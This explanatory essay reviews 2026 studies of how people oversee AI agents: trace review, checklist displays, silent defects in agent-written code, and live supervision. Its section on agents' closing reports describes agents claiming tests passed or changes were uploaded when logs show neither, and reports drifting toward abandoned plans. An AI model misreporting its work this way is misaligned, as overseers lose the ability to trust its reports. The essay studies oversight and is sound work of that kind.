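Someone reviewing an AI agent's work usually has more time than a driver, who has seconds to respond to a single takeover request, but also has far more to look at. An *agent* carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor, and people often leave it running while they do something else. They then judge the result from a *trace*, the record of the agent's plan, actions, screenshots and summaries.

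### What a trace contains

Magentic-UI, a research system from Microsoft, produces a typical trace. It first writes a plan, which the user can edit. While it works, it adds a line of text for each action and a short summary for each group of actions. A panel beside the text shows the browser live and keeps screenshots. Magentic-UI then gives a final answer.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied how well people find errors in agent traces. One participant used Magentic-UI to order a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the log, which listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart in the browser held only two.

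| Part of the trace | Where it comes from | Could it reveal the missing item? |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The agent writes it before acting | No, nothing had gone wrong yet |
| Action list | The agent writes it while acting | No, it listed three items |
| Summaries and final answer | The agent writes them afterwards | Only if the agent looked at the cart again |
| Live view | The browser | Yes, while the cart was on screen |
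| Screenshots | The browser | Yes, if one of them showed the cart |

The agent writes most of the trace, so a summary that agrees with the action list may repeat the agent's mistake. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes two cases in which an agent gave a wrong final answer while the screen showed evidence against it. In one, the page still displayed a "pending" status. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common the problem is.

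Reviewers also have to find the relevant screenshots. *HANSEL* (2026) analysed 96 traces of web tasks and found that agents took an average of 12.3 steps, of which only 3.1 contained evidence for checking the answer. It presents a tool that uses a language model to pick out the relevant pages and highlight the evidence. This saves searching, but a reviewer who reads only the highlights will miss a page that contradicts the answer if the model overlooks it.

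### What people missed with the standard trace

In the first of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, twelve employees of a large technology company ran several tasks at once in Magentic-UI. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and try again, so the results reflect what the employees and the agent achieved together.

| Task | Finished attempts that were wrong |
|---|---|
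| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart | 1 of 9 |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent hadn't scrolled down to the appetiser section, although its heading was visible. In six of the aquarium attempts, it couldn't find the child price, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed, one because Magentic-UI raised the question and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

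Many participants looked only at the final answer, or checked the trace only if the answer seemed odd. An estimated price looks like any other price in a final answer, so it gives them no reason to check the trace. Even reviewers who suspect a problem may not act on it, as with the teaching experts who noticed wrong scores. One participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

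Some faults went uncorrected for reasons other than a failure of review. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and considered that good enough. Others changed their request after seeing the first results. Users may therefore disagree about whether the same output is acceptable.

### Flowchart, citations or checklist

For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter displays and kept the full trace available beside them. The *flowchart* showed the main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The *citation* display gave a short written justification for the answer, with underlined phrases that opened screenshots. The *specification* display listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met. It also listed the assumptions behind the answer, such as a museum visitor bringing no guests.

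Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged finished tasks with each display.

| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts on wrong answers | 9 of 23 | 12 of 23 | 15 of 23 |
| Correct verdicts on right answers | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Average time per task | 391 s | 390 s | 525 s |
| Average preference rank (1 is best) | 2.75 | 2.17 | 2.08 |

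(The counts come from the published percentages. For some tasks, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct verdict.)

The specification display did best, but each display was tested on a different set of three tasks, only two of which had wrong answers. The flowchart's two errors may have been harder to find. People also spent longer with the specification display and consulted the full trace more often (eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations), which could explain some of its advantage. Nobody judged these tasks with the standard trace alone, so the study can't show whether any of the displays improved on it.

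Participants' comments help explain the flowchart's low score. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Sensible steps can still lead to a wrong answer if the agent misreads a page, and a flowchart leaves out that detail.

### A checklist linked to the trace

The third study combined the specification display with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the reviewer to the relevant text and screenshot.

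Twelve new participants judged four finished tasks with this interface and four with the standard trace. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. The researchers balanced the order of the interfaces and which tasks went with each, so this comparison is much fairer than the previous one.

| | Standard trace | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
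| Time taken when people found the error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when people missed the error (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

*Hedges' g* expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, so that researchers can compare effects on time, accuracy and confidence. For two separate sets of judgements, the formula is:

g = J × (M_new − M_standard) / s

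M is the average for each interface and s is the pooled standard deviation. J is a correction slightly below 1, because small samples tend to exaggerate effects. For the time taken to find errors, J is 0.97 and s is 61.7 seconds:

g = 0.97 × (229.6 − 270.8) / 61.7 = −0.65

By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. These labels don't measure how certain the effect is. A study in which 12 people each use both interfaces has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.9 standard deviations. The time saving is a medium effect, but its interval includes zero, so the new interface may not save time. The interval for accuracy extends from a moderate loss to a large gain.

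The published averages also imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. Accuracy rose only because people wrongly rejected two right answers with the standard trace and none with the new interface. The study therefore gives no evidence that the new interface helps people catch more errors, though a larger study might find some benefit.

The change in confidence is concerning, although its interval only just excludes zero and was calculated as if the 11 missed errors with each interface came from different people. Some participants may have missed two. The confidence ratings also became less informative. With the standard trace, people were more confident when they accepted a right answer (5.05) than when they accepted a wrong one (3.64). With the new interface, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82, so lower confidence was no longer a sign that the answer might be wrong.

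The green ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers added them by hand to match the agent's account, even where it was false. In the pizza order, a requirement for three items in the cart would have had a green tick. A reviewer who opened the linked screenshot of the cart and counted the items would have found the mistake. Participants often checked things with a clear answer, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere.

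### What each kind of display hides

A process-centred display such as the flowchart shows the steps the agent took. For the aquarium question, it might show the agent opening the website, collecting prices, multiplying them by the number of visits and subtracting. These steps look the same whether the child's price is real or estimated. The display also doesn't show what the agent never did, such as checking the price for residents. Similarly, an AI's step-by-step account of its sales analysis hid the missing holidays from the business users reviewing it.

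An outcome-centred display such as the specification compares the result with the request. It can list the estimated price as an assumption, or the missing price as an unmet requirement. One participant preferred this display because it showed what the agent could not find. But it separates the evidence from the order of events, which some people found confusing. It also covers only the requirements and assumptions that someone thought to list, and two participants in the third study suspected that a very short list of assumptions was incomplete.

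An outcome-centred display can also hide harmful actions that don't affect the answer. If an agent found the right train fare but also signed the user up for a newsletter, the display could still show a tick beside every requirement for the fare. The three studies mostly tested answers to questions, where the result matters more than how the agent reached it. When an agent can spend money, send messages or delete files, reviewers need to see those actions even if the result is correct.

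For questions with a definite answer, a checklist linked to the trace seems the better starting point, though the evidence is limited. Its ticks would be more useful if they were based on the web page rather than on the agent's account of it. Researchers could test this by giving reviewers the same checklist with ticks based on one source or the other, and including errors that the agent had reported as successes.

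### Silent and visible defects in code

Programmers who use coding agents often rely on automatic tests to find errors. A *silent defect* is a fault that these tests don't catch. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined how well programmers find such defects. Each of the 36 participants used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. The agent wrote correct code for two tasks, code with a silent defect for two, and code that visibly failed the tests for two. The researchers told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

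Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. They readily dealt with the visible failures, but they couldn't move on until the tests passed.

How often participants fixed the defect depended heavily on the task. One program combined overlapping class times but wrongly merged classes that ran back to back, and only 1 of 12 participants fixed it. Another calculated members' bills but ignored refunds, and 9 of 12 fixed it. The 39% therefore applies only to these six silent defects.

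More skilled programmers also fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these rates are rough. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Nearly all participants did some checking of their own, but they often checked the wrong thing.

| How far the review got | Tasks |
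|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

The billing task shows why general checks fail. The program ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In 29 of the 43 unsuccessful reviews, participants never tested a risk specific to the task. Some asked the agent to check its own code or write the tests. This can work if the programmer knows what the tests cover, but otherwise the agent decides both what code to write and what to check.

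Participants fixed 51% of silent defects in the second half of the experiment, after seeing how their first three programs had performed, compared with 28% in the first half. They were no more likely to do additional checks (91% compared with 92%), but they recognised the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31%. Practice may explain some of this improvement.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and the tasks also differed. Overall, participants fixed 39% of silent defects before a visible failure and 40% after one.

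### Why activity and confidence are poor signs of careful review

After missing a silent defect, participants rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect (4.30 versus 4.12 in the first half, and 4.22 versus 3.94 in the second), so asking programmers whether they are sure would reveal little about whether they had missed one.

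Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with each person's usual rating. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher for the one they fixed. People who generally gave high ratings did not check more than people who gave low ones, so a manager couldn't use the ratings to compare two reviewers. Participants also gave the ratings after the task, so finding a defect may have convinced them that they had been thorough.

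Typing and mouse movements were also poor guides. Participants spent 62% of the time not typing when they fixed a silent defect and 43% when they missed it. They may have been reading the code and thinking, which software that measures keystrokes would record as inactivity. They also spent longer on tasks in which they fixed the defect, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8. But the longer time includes the repair, and participants may have spent some of the pauses waiting for the agent, so neither difference shows that making people slow down would help them find defects.

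The researchers also used smart glasses to record where participants looked. Participants' gaze was steadier when they resolved the defect, with 147 fixations (pauses on one spot) a minute, compared with 167 when they didn't. This difference may have reflected different people's reading habits, because the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed the other made about seven more fixations a minute on the one they fixed. People can also look at a line of code without comparing it with the requirements, just as radiologists can look at a cancer and dismiss it.

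Smartwatch measures of heart activity and breathing didn't reliably distinguish the three kinds of code, or resolved defects from missed ones. The pulse signal from the glasses was too noisy to use. Whole-task averages could hide brief changes, so better measurements might reveal a difference. For now, these signals offer no basis for an alarm that detects when a reviewer has stopped paying attention.

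A company could measure its reviewers more directly by planting known defects and recording how many they fix. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also recommends measuring how well oversight works in practice, and argues that supervising agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before the experiment said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI now generated all their code. If that is common, programmers may gradually lose the skill that helped participants find silent defects, but the experiment was too short to test this.

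### What agents report about their own work

Programmers often read only a coding agent's closing message, which may describe the files it changed and the tests it ran. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such messages with automatic logs of the agents' actions, using data from 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with agents on their own projects.

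On average, a closing report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. This mainly reflects how much shorter reports are than logs, and a useful summary has to leave out most actions. The method matched each statement in a report to at most one action, so "I updated the twelve test files" would count as covering one. The typical report made four statements and the typical session contained 59 actions, so a report of that length could cover at most 7% of them.

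False statements are a bigger problem than omissions. According to one report, all tests had passed, but the agent had only searched the test files, not run them. According to another, the agent had uploaded its changes to a shared server, but the log contained no upload. A reader can't detect either error from the report alone.

It is unclear how common such statements are. The researchers checked 99 statements by hand and found no supporting action in the log for 63 of them. The rate for all statements may be lower, because these were ones that a simple search for file names and commands couldn't settle. A language model judged 67% of the same statements to be supported, while the hand check found support for 36%. Someone who used this model to check an agent's report would often be falsely reassured.

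Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports drift towards the original plan when the agent departs from it. They reduced the plan P, the log L and the report R to sequences of six types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then calculated:

divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

repair index = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in the same order in both sequences, and |P| and |R| are the lengths of the plan and the report. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads two files and edits one, but reports that it read a file, edited it and ran the tests. The report shares three steps with the plan and two with the log, so the repair index is 3/3 − 2/3 = 0.33. A positive value means that the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the log.

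The median index was zero across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, so reports weren't generally biased towards the plan. But the index rose with divergence (rank correlation 0.55), and the researchers conclude that agents' reports drift back towards plans the agents have abandoned.

Part of this correlation follows from the formulas. If the log contains the whole plan in order, divergence is zero, and any series of steps that the report shares with the plan also appears in the log. The repair index can therefore be positive only when the agent departs from its plan. Researchers could measure how much of the correlation this explains by pairing each plan and log with a report from a different session. Until someone does that, the false claims about tests are better evidence that a report can describe work the agent didn't do than the correlation is.

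An interface could help by linking each claimed result to the action that verified it. For example, "All tests pass" would link to a test run, or carry a warning if the log contained none. These links wouldn't reveal silent defects, which pass the tests.

### Supervising an agent while it works

Some mistakes are hard to undo by the time anyone reads a report, so users also supervise agents before and during the work. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight: controls set in advance, planning together with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) explains that a good plan isn't enough, because an agent can misunderstand the goal when it writes the plan and then make further mistakes when it carries the plan out.

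Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, tested four oversight strategies with 48 people on live websites. The strategies differed in how users divided the work with the agent and how closely they were involved. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but these strategies didn't help users as much with stopping the problematic actions that did appear on screen. Participants' comments suggest that they needed to recognise when an action required their judgement, as well as keep control of the agent.

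Watching an agent can also distract people from the page it is using. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied websites with manipulative designs, such as defaults and hidden terms that work against the user. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for these tricks when they supervised an agent, often because they stopped it when it did something unexpected. Stopping the agent prevents harm but leaves the task unfinished. However, the interface showed the agent's written plan beside the live browser, so participants had to divide their attention. Some focused on working out what the agent was doing and paid less attention to the website.

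Magentic-UI already asks for permission before actions it can't reverse, such as payments. The content of that request matters as much as its timing. For the pizza order, a request that repeated the agent's log would have listed three items, although the cart held only two. Showing the cart itself would have given the customer a chance to notice the missing item and add it before paying.
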